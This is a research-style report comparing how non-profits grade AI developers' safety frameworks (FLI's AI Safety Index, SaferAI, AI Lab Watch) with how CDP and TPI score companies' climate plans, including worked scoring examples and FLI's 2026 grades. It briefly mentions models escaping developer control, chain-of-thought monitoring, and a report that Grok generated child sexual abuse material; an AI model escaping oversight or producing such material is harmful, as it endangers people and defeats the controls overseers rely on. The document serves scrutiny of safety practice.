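# Independent ratings of AI developers' safety practices, and what they can learn from climate plan assessors

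## Why AI developers are being rated, and what climate assessors do

Several non-profit groups grade the companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, on how they manage the risk of those models doing severe harm. For example, a model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out large cyberattacks, or escape its developer's control. These groups are raters, outside bodies that publish comparable scores or grades of companies. Raters cannot fine or license anyone. They read what companies publish, sometimes send them questions, and publish grades that customers, staff, investors and lawmakers can use.

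Non-profits have collected and compared companies' climate information since the early 2000s. Their experience is relevant to AI raters, who all face the question of whether a company can earn a good grade with words alone.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Many of the documents AI raters read are safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they will identify, assess and limit severe risks from their models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

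Most frameworks have an if-then structure. The developer picks a dangerous capability, sets a level of it in advance (a capability threshold), tests new models against that level, and specifies the protections it will add if a model reaches it. Anthropic, for instance, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections are mostly security to stop thieves copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and limits on what users can get the model to do. Many developers promise to halt development if the protections aren't ready. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks then in existence and found safeguards on released models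 in all twelve, capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

Anthropic published the first one that September. The practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company also agreed to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how it would stay below that point. In the extreme case where it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.

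Four more companies signed later. By December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had not, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged Mistral and Zhipu, by then known as Z.ai, to publish a framework.

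Some laws now require the safety frameworks that companies voluntarily promised in Seoul. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and developers who sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must give theirs to the EU's AI Office.

### Why frameworks are hard to judge

A safety framework is a set of promises about future conduct, worded by the company that has to keep them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies attached phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant steps like pausing development. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a measurable definition. An outsider can't tell from this wording whether a company fully intends to act and wants room to adapt because the science is young, or is leaving itself a way out.

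A firmly worded commitment can still be weak. A developer can commit to a capability threshold but set it too high to catch a dangerous model, or commit to an outside audit but hire an auditor who lacks the expertise to find anything. Stelling and colleagues concede that their scoring would miss both problems, because it checks only whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good. Judging quality is hard even for specialists. Alaga and colleagues (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed criteria for grading these documents and warned that the judgement calls involved limit who could apply them credibly.

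It is also hard to check whether a company does what it wrote. Some lapses are visible. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, after committing in its framework to share such results. People noticed because a public document was missing, but most lapses inside a company would leave no such sign. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also can't easily tell a company that does little from one that does a lot but publishes little. Stelling and colleagues similarly say that they may underrate a developer with strong practices and thin documents, or overrate one with detailed commitments and poor follow-through, and that nobody outside can tell which has happened without independent auditing.

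Companies also change their promises. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line, some by making the pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The Seoul text lets companies revise their approach as the science develops, provided they explain their reasons in public. But when a company revises without a change log or a justification, readers can't tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

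All this leaves room for safety-washing, the AI counterpart of greenwashing, in which a developer uses statements, documents or selective evidence to appear safer than it is. Suppose a developer promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. Its staff ask the next model thirty questions in an afternoon, make no serious attempt to get round its refusals, and announce that the model passed its biosecurity evaluation. The company has kept its promise and told no lie, but readers now believe it checked far more carefully than it did.

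Raters can make this worse. If a grade depends on what a company's document says, the easiest way to raise the grade is to improve the document. Stelling and colleagues note that public assessment may encourage companies to write strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

### The climate precedent

Investors had a similar difficulty with companies' climate claims. Over the past two decades, many large companies began to publish emissions figures, then targets, and then transition plans, which describe how a company will bring its business into line with climate targets. One company might promise to halve emissions from its own factories but leave out those from its products, while another might count its products but rely on buying offsets. Investors can't tell from such plans which company is doing more, so assessors ask every company the same questions. Assessors began by collecting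 basic emissions data, before most transition plans existed, and moved on to plans as companies began to write them.

CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, is the older of the two main climate assessors. It launched in 2001, according to Trellis' *Why CDP faces an uncertain future after 25 years of progress*, and works by questionnaire. Its first request for emissions data drew 235 responses, some from organisations that had little idea where to begin. Paul Dickinson, a co-founder, recalled a large logistics company that reported no emissions and acknowledged those from its trucks and aircraft only when he asked if it was sure. CDP's leverage comes from the investors and large buyers that request data through it. Its *Letter to the Board* formally invites companies each year, on behalf of their investors, to disclose, and large buyers use the same system to question their suppliers.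 In the 2025 round, CDP (2026) reported, 640 investors with US$127 trillion in assets asked for data, more than 22,100 companies answered, and nearly 20,000 of those received a score. The questions now also cover water, forests, plastics and biodiversity. The number of companies disclosing fell in 2025 for the first time.

The Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI) began in January 2017. It is led by asset owners (pension funds and similar institutions whose money fund managers invest), and its research centre is at the London School of Economics. *TPI's methodology report* (Jahn, Ingham and Dietz, 2023) states that 143 investors with about US$60 trillion in combined assets had pledged support by September 2023. TPI concentrates on companies with a high impact on the climate, such as electricity utilities and oil and gas producers. It sends out no questionnaire of its own and uses only public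 information, partly to push companies to publish more and partly to treat them all alike. In 2023 it added a top level to its assessment, covering transition planning, in which analysts check, for example, whether a company has quantified how much each planned action will contribute to its target.

### Process scores and outcome scores

TPI assesses each company twice. Its Management Quality assessment covers governance, including whether the company has a climate policy, makes a board member responsible for it, and discloses its emissions. This is a process score, meaning a score for policies, plans and management systems. An outcome score is a score for measured results, such as emissions or harm. TPI's Carbon Performance assessment is much closer to an outcome score. It compares a company's emissions pathway with what the goals of the Paris Agreement would require of its sector, but the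 pathway includes the company's commitments as well as what it has already achieved.

TPI rates carbon management and emissions performance separately because research does not show a clear-cut relationship between them. Jahn and colleagues note that some companies with good carbon management have high emissions, possibly because the biggest emitters are under the most pressure to manage them. They cite some evidence that good management, while unrelated to current emissions, leads to lower emissions later. They also cite companies that manage carbon well but have never set an ambitious target. A process score therefore seems to be of some use in predicting future results, but a rater who has only that score should be modest about what it predicts.

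AI raters mostly have process scores. There are three main ones:

- The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index, now in its fourth edition. A panel of seven outside experts gives letter grades to nine companies across six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection.
- SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, rates safety frameworks and nothing else. Stelling and colleagues, who did the work there, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria.
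- AI Lab Watch is a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, who described it in Stein-Perlman's *Introducing AI Lab Watch* as unincorporated, unfunded and the work of one person. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced a rebuilt version, Stein-Perlman expressed unease about the numbers and called the site mostly a collection of information.

SaferAI designed its rating as a process score. The Future of Life Institute intends one area of its rating, Current Harms, to measure demonstrated outcomes, and relies largely on benchmarks, which are standardised tests of how models behave. One of its reviewers called the result "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute agrees that benchmarks miss harms such as deaths that families have attributed to chatbots.

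### How far the comparison carries

Climate and AI raters are in much the same position. The Seoul frameworks, like many transition plans, began as voluntary documents, and companies in both fields supply most of the evidence about themselves. Companies also make promises long before raters can check whether they have kept them. A net-zero target may fall due in 2050, after the executives who set it have retired, and a safety framework covers what a developer will do about capabilities its models may not have yet.

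The biggest difference is that emissions have a common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide from a steel mill warms the planet as much as a tonne from a power station, so an analyst can add up the tonnes, divide them by output and compare the result with a benchmark. AI risk has no such unit. No company that Stelling and colleagues examined publishes probability or severity scores for the dangers it has modelled, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Nobody knows how to convert AI models' benchmark scores into a probability of catastrophe. The worst outcomes that frameworks address have never happened, so a clean record can't show whether a developer was careful or lucky. Some of these outcomes would also be irreversible, which rules out learning from accidents as older high-risk industries did.

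CDP scores nearly 20,000 companies, many of them listed on stock exchanges, while the AI raters cover about a dozen developers at most. With so few companies, a rater can study each one closely. SaferAI's team, for example, wrote out its reasoning and suggested improvements for all 780 pairings of company and criterion. But a rater can learn little from a dozen companies about what ordinary good practice looks like. Some of the developers are also privately held, which weakens the investor pressure that CDP and TPI depend on. A pension fund can question the board of a listed oil company, vote against its directors or sell its shares, but it has no such influence over a company whose shares it can't buy.

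AI developers change their practices within months. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from between February and May 2026, and a fifth after that. The version that Stelling and colleagues scored for their December 2025 paper dated from May 2025, and Anthropic replaced it in February 2026. By comparison, TPI released successive versions of its Management Quality method two years apart, in November 2021 and November 2023, and planned to show results under both until at least 2025.

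## How CDP and the Transition Pathway Initiative score a company

CDP and TPI both sort companies into levels, and both keep a company at a lower level if it has missed something basic, however well it does elsewhere. But small differences in their rules can put the same company near the top of one system and in the middle of the other.

### Who answers CDP's questionnaire

Companies usually answer CDP's questionnaire because they were asked to. According to CDP's *FAQs*, those who can ask include investors, large buyers, banks and initiatives such as RE100, whose members commit to renewable electricity. CDP reported that in 2025, separately from investors' requests, more than 270 large buyers asked some 45,000 suppliers to respond. Companies can also respond without being asked. The 2026 questionnaire was open from June to October, but companies had to submit by 16 September to be sure of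 a score.

CDP's questionnaire has modules on governance, business strategy and environmental performance, among others. Every company gets the climate questions. A company gets the questions on forests and water only if a requester wants the answers, if its industry typically has a large impact on forests or water, if it has found such issues in its own business, or if it opts in. CDP also adds questions for each sector that brings in at least 20% of a company's revenue, but scores only those for the main sector. A company that earned 60% of its revenue from food and 40% from chemicals would get both sets, but its chemicals answers would not affect its grade.

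CDP asks about plastics, biodiversity and, since 2026, the ocean, but does not score the answers, which gives companies time to learn how to measure these things. Smaller companies can fill in a shorter questionnaire, which CDP scores on climate alone. From 2026 they can earn an "SME A", which CDP does not treat as equivalent to an A on the full questionnaire.

If investors ask a company to respond and it doesn't, CDP labels it "Did not disclose" on each environmental issue they asked about. A company whose response contains too little to score gets the same label. The label is not part of the D to A scale, and CDP says it is not a judgement of how the company treats the environment. That is fair to companies that don't respond for reasons unrelated to their environmental performance, but a company that expects a D may prefer the label.

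### How CDP turns answers into a grade

CDP awards points at four levels, which correspond to letter grades:

- Disclosure (D- or D) measures how complete the answers are. Nearly every question carries disclosure points, with more for questions that ask for a lot of data or for data that investors and buyers consider important.
- Awareness (C- or C) measures how thoroughly the company has assessed the way environmental issues bear on its business. It doesn't show that the company has done anything about them.
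- Management (B- or B) rewards evidence of action, such as steps to reduce a risk the company has identified.
- Leadership (A- or A) rewards what CDP and the organisations it works with regard as best practice.

In principle, a company could earn all its disclosure points by reporting in full that its emissions had doubled. CDP also groups questions into categories such as governance, targets and risk disclosure, and weights these categories by importance only at the management and leadership levels.

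CDP scores a company level by level, starting with disclosure. To move up, a company must reach a minimum score at its current level and meet all of that level's essential criteria, which points earned elsewhere cannot replace. A company that fails either test stays at its current level, "even if there are areas of strong performance".

CDP used to apply essential criteria only to the A grade. In 2024 it extended them to the awareness, management and leadership levels for climate, so a company could no longer get even a C if certain basic facts were missing. For forests and water, the criteria still apply only to the A grade. The accounting firm KPMG found no new essential criteria in the 2026 questionnaire.

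Sweep, which sells carbon-management software, says a company must earn at least 80% of the points on every level below the one it wants to reach, and gets a minus if it earns less than about 45% on its final level. These numbers may not hold for every year, since the consultancy Nexio Projects (2026) warns that thresholds can change. Under Sweep's thresholds, a company that meets all the essential criteria and earns 95% of the disclosure points, 85% of the awareness points and 60% of the management points gets a B. Even perfect answers to the leadership questions would not raise it to an A-, because it hasn't reached 80% at the management level.

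Automated systems do most of the scoring. Outside partners trained by CDP read the free-text answers, and CDP's own team then checks the results for consistency. All of them use only the company's response. Links and attachments don't count unless the methodology makes an exception, and CDP doesn't consider significant activities missing from the response until the final leadership stage. A company that suspects a mistake can appeal, but CDP may then re-examine the whole response, including parts the company didn't complain about, so an appeal carries some risk.

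### What an A requires

Companies report emissions in three categories. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own facilities and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, heat and steam it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, from its suppliers' factories to its customers' use of its products.

For a leadership grade, CDP expects a company to have built environmental issues fully into its business strategy. Such a company might publish a transition plan in line with 1.5°C of warming, track its progress and work with its suppliers on environmental issues. It may also have a target for its Scope 1 and 2 emissions approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, a body CDP helped set up that checks corporate targets against climate science. CDP also scores governance, including board oversight of environmental issues.

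To score an A rather than an A-, a company must also have a third party verify its emissions figures. Sweep says the verification must cover all Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions and at least 70% of Scope 3 emissions. CarbonStop, another carbon-management firm, reports that the 2026 rules are stricter about verification documents, which must now name the verifier, the method and the standard, and make clear which data the verifier covered.

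Few companies earn an A. CDP's A List names those with at least one, whether for climate, water or forests. The latest list, published on 2 December 2026, has 1,032 companies, or 6% of the roughly 17,200 that CDP scored (池田, 2026, *花王などCDPのAリスト入り、2026年も日本企業が世界最多に*). An A is most common for climate, at 5%, compared with 2% for water and 0.3% for forests (Sustainability Online, 2026, *Small group of businesses taking the lead on environmental stewardship, says CDP*). Only 39 companies earned an A in all three, while a quarter of those assessed got a C or D for climate.

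CDP's A List was shorter in 2025. CDP Turkey's *CDP 2025 Scoring Results and A List Announced* gave an original count of 877 companies, and CDP now lists 899, or 5% of those it scored that year. The count may have risen because CDP leaves out scores under appeal until it settles them. CDP also raises the standard for an A over time, so a company can lose its A even if it does no worse than before.

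### TPI's Management Quality staircase

Version 5.0 of TPI's Management Quality method has 23 yes-or-no indicators, which Jahn and colleagues arranged as a staircase:

| Level | Indicators | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Unaware | 1 | Acknowledge climate change as a significant business issue |
| 1: Awareness | 2 | Recognise it as a risk or opportunity; have a climate policy |
| 2: Building capacity | 2 | Set an emissions target of any kind; publish Scope 1 and 2 emissions |
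| 3: Integrating into operational decisions | 7 | Give the board responsibility; set a target with a number in it; report some Scope 3 emissions; have its operational emissions verified; support climate policy; have a process for managing climate risk; in some sectors, disclose the largest sources of Scope 3 emissions |
| 4: Strategic assessment | 6 | Set a target more than five years out; link executive pay to climate performance; include climate in strategy and financial planning; study climate scenarios; disclose the carbon price it uses internally; list the actions that will meet its targets |
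| 5: Transition planning and implementation | 5 | Quantify what each action will contribute; explain the role of offsets; commit to phasing out investment in carbon-intensive assets; align future capital spending with its targets; have a policy for when its trade associations contradict its climate policy |

The order follows how Jahn and colleagues think companies tend to develop. A company typically starts with a general statement, adds short-term targets, and later makes them longer-term and more precise. Its reporting likewise begins with part of its own operations and expands to cover its suppliers and products.

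TPI requires a company to have a yes on every indicator at one level before it can move to the next. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) supplies TPI's data. According to its operating manual, *Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI) Management Quality Scores* (2026), a company enters Level 3 once it has met the five indicators at Levels 0 to 2, even if it meets none of Level 3's own. It likewise enters Level 5 by finishing Level 4, so a Level 5 company may not have met any of the transition-planning indicators that give the level its name. A company that meets every indicator gets Five Star status, which LSEG records as a score of 6.

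The levels are therefore easy to misread. The TPI Centre's *Publication of updated TPI MQ data and upcoming fivefold expansion in 2026* (2025) put 55% of about 2,000 companies on Level 3, 18% below it and 27% above. The centre took the 55% as confirmation that companies commonly integrate climate into operational decisions. But a company that meets every Level 3 indicator moves up, so every company on Level 3 lacks at least one of them, and some may lack all. Level 3 also has more indicators than any other level, so companies have more requirements to meet before they can leave it.

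Jahn and colleagues wanted indicators simple enough for anyone, including the company, to see why it had passed or failed. The indicators had to suit every sector, so that investors could compare an airline with a cement maker. Where possible, they had to use data that companies already reported or investors commonly requested. The results had to be useful to pension funds with little climate expertise. The team tested version 5.0 on more than 500 companies, checking whether the data existed, whether analysts could judge the indicators consistently and whether companies' results differed enough to distinguish them. It dropped one indicator on lobbying because applying it required an exhaustive list of climate-focused organisations. It added Level 5 partly because meeting earlier, once-demanding indicators had become standard practice.

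### How TPI gets its answers

TPI uses only public information to assess companies. LSEG contacts each company to check that it has found everything relevant, but accepts nothing in confidence. A company that scores badly because it never published a policy can fix this only by publishing it. LSEG also doesn't estimate missing data, so gaps in disclosure count against the company.

An ordinary reader may be unable to check some of the "public" evidence behind a TPI level. Where a company hasn't published something itself, LSEG looks for it in the company's CDP response. Until the end of 2024, anyone with a CDP login could read a limited number of the public responses, usually 20, but most outsiders now need a data licence from CDP.

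The work takes a lot of people. LSEG has more than 600 researchers who collect sustainability data, including over 100 who work on climate. Software suggests relevant passages from company reports, a person decides what to record, and an algorithm calculates the level. Companies can then review the result. According to Jahn and colleagues, TPI publishes its original assessment if it finds a company's objection unconvincing. If the company takes legal action, TPI withholds the assessment but names the company as having challenged it.

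The scoring rules didn't change in 2026. LSEG moved from version 4 to version 5 in April 2025, and its July 2026 manual added material for new EU rules on ESG ratings (scores of companies' environmental, social or governance profile) but kept the same calculation. Coverage is growing. LSEG now calculates Management Quality scores for more than 15,000 companies and updates them weekly. The TPI Centre updates its free website once a year. In December 2025 it announced that the website would grow from about 2,000 companies to about 10,000, including some outside the highest-emitting sectors, but it later postponed the release to "later in 2026".

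### A worked example of gating

Marlock Power, an invented electricity company, has a board committee on climate, long-term targets, a carbon price, executive pay linked to emissions and a fully quantified transition plan. It meets every indicator at Levels 4 and 5 but misses one at Level 3, because nobody outside the company has ever verified its emissions figures.

The indicator on the largest sources of Scope 3 emissions doesn't apply to electricity companies, so Marlock is assessed on 22 indicators and meets 21. A plain average would give it 95%, but gating puts it on Level 3.

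A second invented company, Tessen Power, has only just begun to address climate change. It acknowledges climate change as a business risk, has a policy, has announced an unquantified target and publishes its Scope 1 and 2 emissions. It meets the five indicators at Levels 0 to 2 and no others, so gating puts it on Level 3 too.

| | Indicators met | Plain average | Average on LSEG's 0–6 scale | Level under gating |
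|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlock Power | 21 of 22 | 95% | 5.7 | 3 |
| Tessen Power | 5 of 22 | 23% | 1.4 | 3 |

Averaging correctly places Marlock far ahead of Tessen, but the score barely reflects that nobody has checked Marlock's emissions figures. Gating makes that gap obvious in the final grade, but it gives a sophisticated company the same grade as a beginner. An investor who wants to tell them apart has to look at the individual indicators.

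Gating also causes sudden jumps in rating. If Marlock pays for verification and publishes the result, it meets all 22 indicators and goes from Level 3 to Five Star. If Tessen does the same, its level doesn't change, because it still lacks five other Level 3 indicators. Under a plain average, this step would raise either company's score by 4.5 percentage points. Gating gives Marlock a strong reason to fix its one weakness, but Tessen gets little reward for any single improvement until it has made all of them.

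Whether Marlock deserves to be held at Level 3 depends on how much the missing indicator matters. There is a good case for holding it there, because its targets and transition plan depend on its emissions figures. The case would be weaker if the missing indicator were support for outside climate policy, which gives an investor little evidence about whether the plan is sound, but TPI's rule would treat that gap the same way.

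### The Carbon Performance test

Management Quality contains almost nothing about how much a company emits. A company has to publish a figure and set a target, but a high figure and a feeble target will do. TPI's Carbon Performance assessment tests the numbers themselves, using a method that CDP and two environmental organisations, the World Resources Institute and WWF, created in 2015. Jahn and colleagues describe it in roughly these steps:

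1. Start with a global carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit while staying within a temperature limit.
2. Divide the budget among years, regions and sectors. Economic models do this mainly by assigning cuts to wherever they are cheapest, with some allowance for politics and the supply of capital. TPI takes most of its scenarios from the International Energy Agency.
3. Divide each sector's emissions by its activity, such as megawatt-hours of electricity, to get an emissions intensity for each year. The resulting path is the sector's benchmark.
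4. Work out the company's past and present intensity from its own disclosures, then project it forward on the assumption that the company meets its targets exactly.
5. Compare the company's path with the benchmark and with those of its competitors.

TPI divides a company's emissions by its activity so that it can compare large companies with small ones. It uses a separate benchmark for each sector because cutting emissions is harder in some industries than in others.

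Most sectors have three benchmarks. The strictest is consistent with a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and the next with a 50% chance of limiting it to 1.65°C. The loosest, National Pledges, reflects the policies that governments had in place or were preparing by about mid-2020, and corresponds to about 2.6°C of warming by 2100.

Suppose Marlock emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and generates 25 million megawatt-hours. Its intensity is 10 ÷ 25, or 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. It promises to halve that to 0.2 by 2035. If the benchmarks for that year were 0.25 for 1.65°C and 0.1 for 1.5°C (both figures invented), Marlock's target would meet the 1.65°C benchmark but not the stricter one. TPI would give Marlock credit for the lower intensity as soon as it assessed the new target, even if Marlock had not yet closed any coal plants.

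Jahn and colleagues mention that an assessor could instead base the projection on what companies disclose about their strategy and spending plans. Companies would then find it harder to score well on promises alone, since one that pledges to leave coal while budgeting for new coal plants would score poorly. This approach would depend on companies disclosing those plans in enough detail.

Emissions intensity can also improve without total emissions falling. If Marlock halved its intensity and doubled its output, it would still emit 10 million tonnes a year. That might be good for the climate if the extra electricity replaced dirtier power from another producer, but Marlock's own path doesn't show whether it would.

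### What each design rewards

CDP rewards companies for answering its questions fully and, at higher score levels, for describing the right actions. CDP itself describes the overall score as a measure of disclosure quality and maturity rather than absolute environmental performance. A company with good practices and a careless response will score badly. Companies can have consultants help with their answers, and since June 2026 CDP has been introducing a tool that uses AI to draft answers from a company's existing reports. The essential criteria direct companies' attention to particular gaps. BSI, a British standards body, advises companies to prioritize the essential criteria for the grade they want, which is what CDP would hope for if it has picked the right criteria.

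TPI rewards companies for publishing and for leaving no gaps, but gives no extra credit for doing something well. A company that ties 1% of its chief executive's bonus to emissions gets the same yes on executive pay as one that ties half. The five Level 5 indicators cover the most demanding subjects, but a company can meet all of them by publishing its own commitments, policies and figures. Only the indicator on verified emissions requires an outside check, and gating prevents a company without one from making up for it by publishing more documents.

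According to Sweep, a company without verification can't get an A from CDP but can still get an A-, so Marlock could finish one step from the top at CDP and in the middle of TPI's scale. CDP decides in advance which gaps should hold a company back, and at which level. This distinguishes between gaps more finely than TPI's rule does, but CDP has to judge what is essential, and companies can dispute its judgement. TPI doesn't have to make that judgement once it has chosen its indicators.

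A company can improve its Carbon Performance result by setting ambitious targets as well as by cutting emissions, but the quality of its management doesn't count. A company rated Five Star for management could still be on an emissions path above every benchmark for its sector. TPI reports the two results separately, so a good management score can't offset a poor emissions path.

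## How the existing AI scorecards reach their grades

CDP and TPI make most of their judgements when they write their rules, and software then does much of the scoring. The AI raters rely more on the judgement of the people who read the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks a panel of experts for letter grades, SaferAI's researchers score each safety framework against checklists, and AI Lab Watch depended on the views of its one author.

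### How FLI chooses companies and gathers evidence

FLI published its first AI Safety Index in November 2024, with grades for six companies, and now aims for two editions a year. The latest came out in July 2026 and covers nine. Staff chose them based on how their models ranked on the Arena leaderboard on 11 April 2026 and whether they were still investing in new frontier systems. FLI also includes at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but FLI kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment. Mistral, the only European company in the index, had no grade in the previous edition.

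FLI assesses these companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | What FLI looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for people who report flaws |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, safeguards against tampering, watermarking, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the published framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk |
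| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds humans, internal monitoring, safety research, support for outside researchers |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy and how the company has treated people who speak up |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions and behaviour rules for models, voluntary schemes, incident reporting, lobbying |

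Companies can do well with words alone more easily in some of these domains than in others. Risk Assessment is meant to count tests a company has run, not promises to run them, but five of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern voluntary cooperation, such as whether a company has signed the EU's code of practice or answered FLI's survey. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got their best grade in that domain.

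FLI's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026. They read research papers, policies, interviews, testimony to governments and the documents that companies publish about their models, and added benchmark results and news reports. Journalists had uncovered some practices that companies hadn't disclosed. FLI also sent out a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered.

The staff then arranged all this into grading sheets, one set for each domain. Each sheet explains what the indicators cover and why they matter, and presents the evidence for each company. It also summarises the relevant Chinese regulations, so that reviewers don't judge Chinese companies by the American and European habit of publishing voluntary policies. The sheets also refer to the EU's code of practice and to state laws in California, New York and Illinois, but FLI tells reviewers to treat these as background,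 not as grading criteria.

### How seven reviewers produce one grade

The seven reviewers include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. Each grades only the domains that suit their expertise. They read the sheets for each domain and give every company a single letter, with written reasons if they wish. The sheets define each grade in absolute terms, so a company can't earn an A just by being better than its rivals.

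FLI sets no weights for the indicators within a domain. One reviewer might base a Governance grade mainly on a company's legal structure, while another might give more weight to its treatment of whistleblowers. FLI converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0. It averages them for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the overall score, whether it has four indicators or ten.

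Without weights, reviewers can consider things a formula would miss, but they can also hold one company to account for a practice that others share. In the latest edition, FLI added an indicator on military use and reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all reversed earlier bans on military applications. xAI and Mistral are also pursuing defence partnerships. Yet reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case, where one criticised its "questionable military engagements". If FLI scored each indicator separately, reviewers would have had to score all nine companies on military use. FLI also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

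The letters exaggerate small differences, so someone comparing two companies should look at the scores as well. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 that FLI requires for a C+. This lowered its grade in FLI's results table, although the text of the same report still calls it a C+. Anthropic's 2.66 is just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. FLI seems to round down the domain letters in the same way. Anthropic's six letters average 2.55, lower than its published score, which suggests that FLI averages the underlying numbers and then picks the letters.

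### FLI's results in July 2026

No company did better than a C+ overall, and three failed:

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
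| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential Safety is the weakest domain, with six of the nine companies getting an F. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which scored higher because they had done more safety research and given more support to outside researchers. One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, arguing that finding a problem doesn't prevent it. There were similar doubts about chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Publishing safety research can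 apparently raise a company's grade in this domain even when reviewers aren't convinced the research will work.

In Risk Assessment, OpenAI came slightly ahead of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly because it tested for more kinds of risk and used a wider range of outside testers. But no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models that FLI assessed. These trials measure how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm, for example by comparing a group that has access to it with a group that doesn't. Almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests either. Only OpenAI disclosed when its outside testing took place relative to its own staff's use of the model, and the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. FLI now recommends that OpenAI assess a model's risks before staff use it widely. The other companies may have done the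 same or worse, but reviewers could not criticise them for it because they did not disclose this information.

Conduct sometimes counted for more than documents. xAI, which has published a safety framework, got better grades in Safety Frameworks and Risk Assessment than Z.ai, which hasn't. But Z.ai ranks higher overall because xAI failed the Current Harms category, where reviewers cited reports that its Grok model had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale. Reviewers also thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but FLI says Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars the signer from criticising the company.

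Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for Safety Frameworks, although neither had a framework. Reviewers gave them a little credit for signing safety commitments and for having dedicated safety teams. One reviewer called the commitments generic, and FLI says both companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety.

FLI also gives each company recommendations, some of them specific. For instance, it tells OpenAI to stop its leadership from overriding the internal safety advisory group, and asks Google DeepMind to establish who can halt a deployment. Its advice to Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek is less useful because all three get the same recommendations word for word.

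### What FLI can't check

FLI calls its inability to verify companies' claims a significant limitation, given the stakes. This affects even the domains meant to measure conduct. When a developer reports that it tried hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities and found none, reviewers can judge whether the described method sounds adequate, but they can't rerun the test or see results the developer left out. A good grade in Risk Assessment therefore shows that a company described its testing convincingly. That is better evidence than a promise to test, but it still comes from the company.

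FLI also designed its indicators around what companies disclose. Developers rarely reveal how much they invest in protecting their model weights from theft, so FLI looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. A developer could assess those risks well and still have poor security. FLI acknowledges that relying on disclosures may also lead it to undervalue safety culture, and that seven reviewers can't cover every relevant field. It also acknowledges that letting reviewers choose their own emphasis makes grades less consistent across reviewers and domains.

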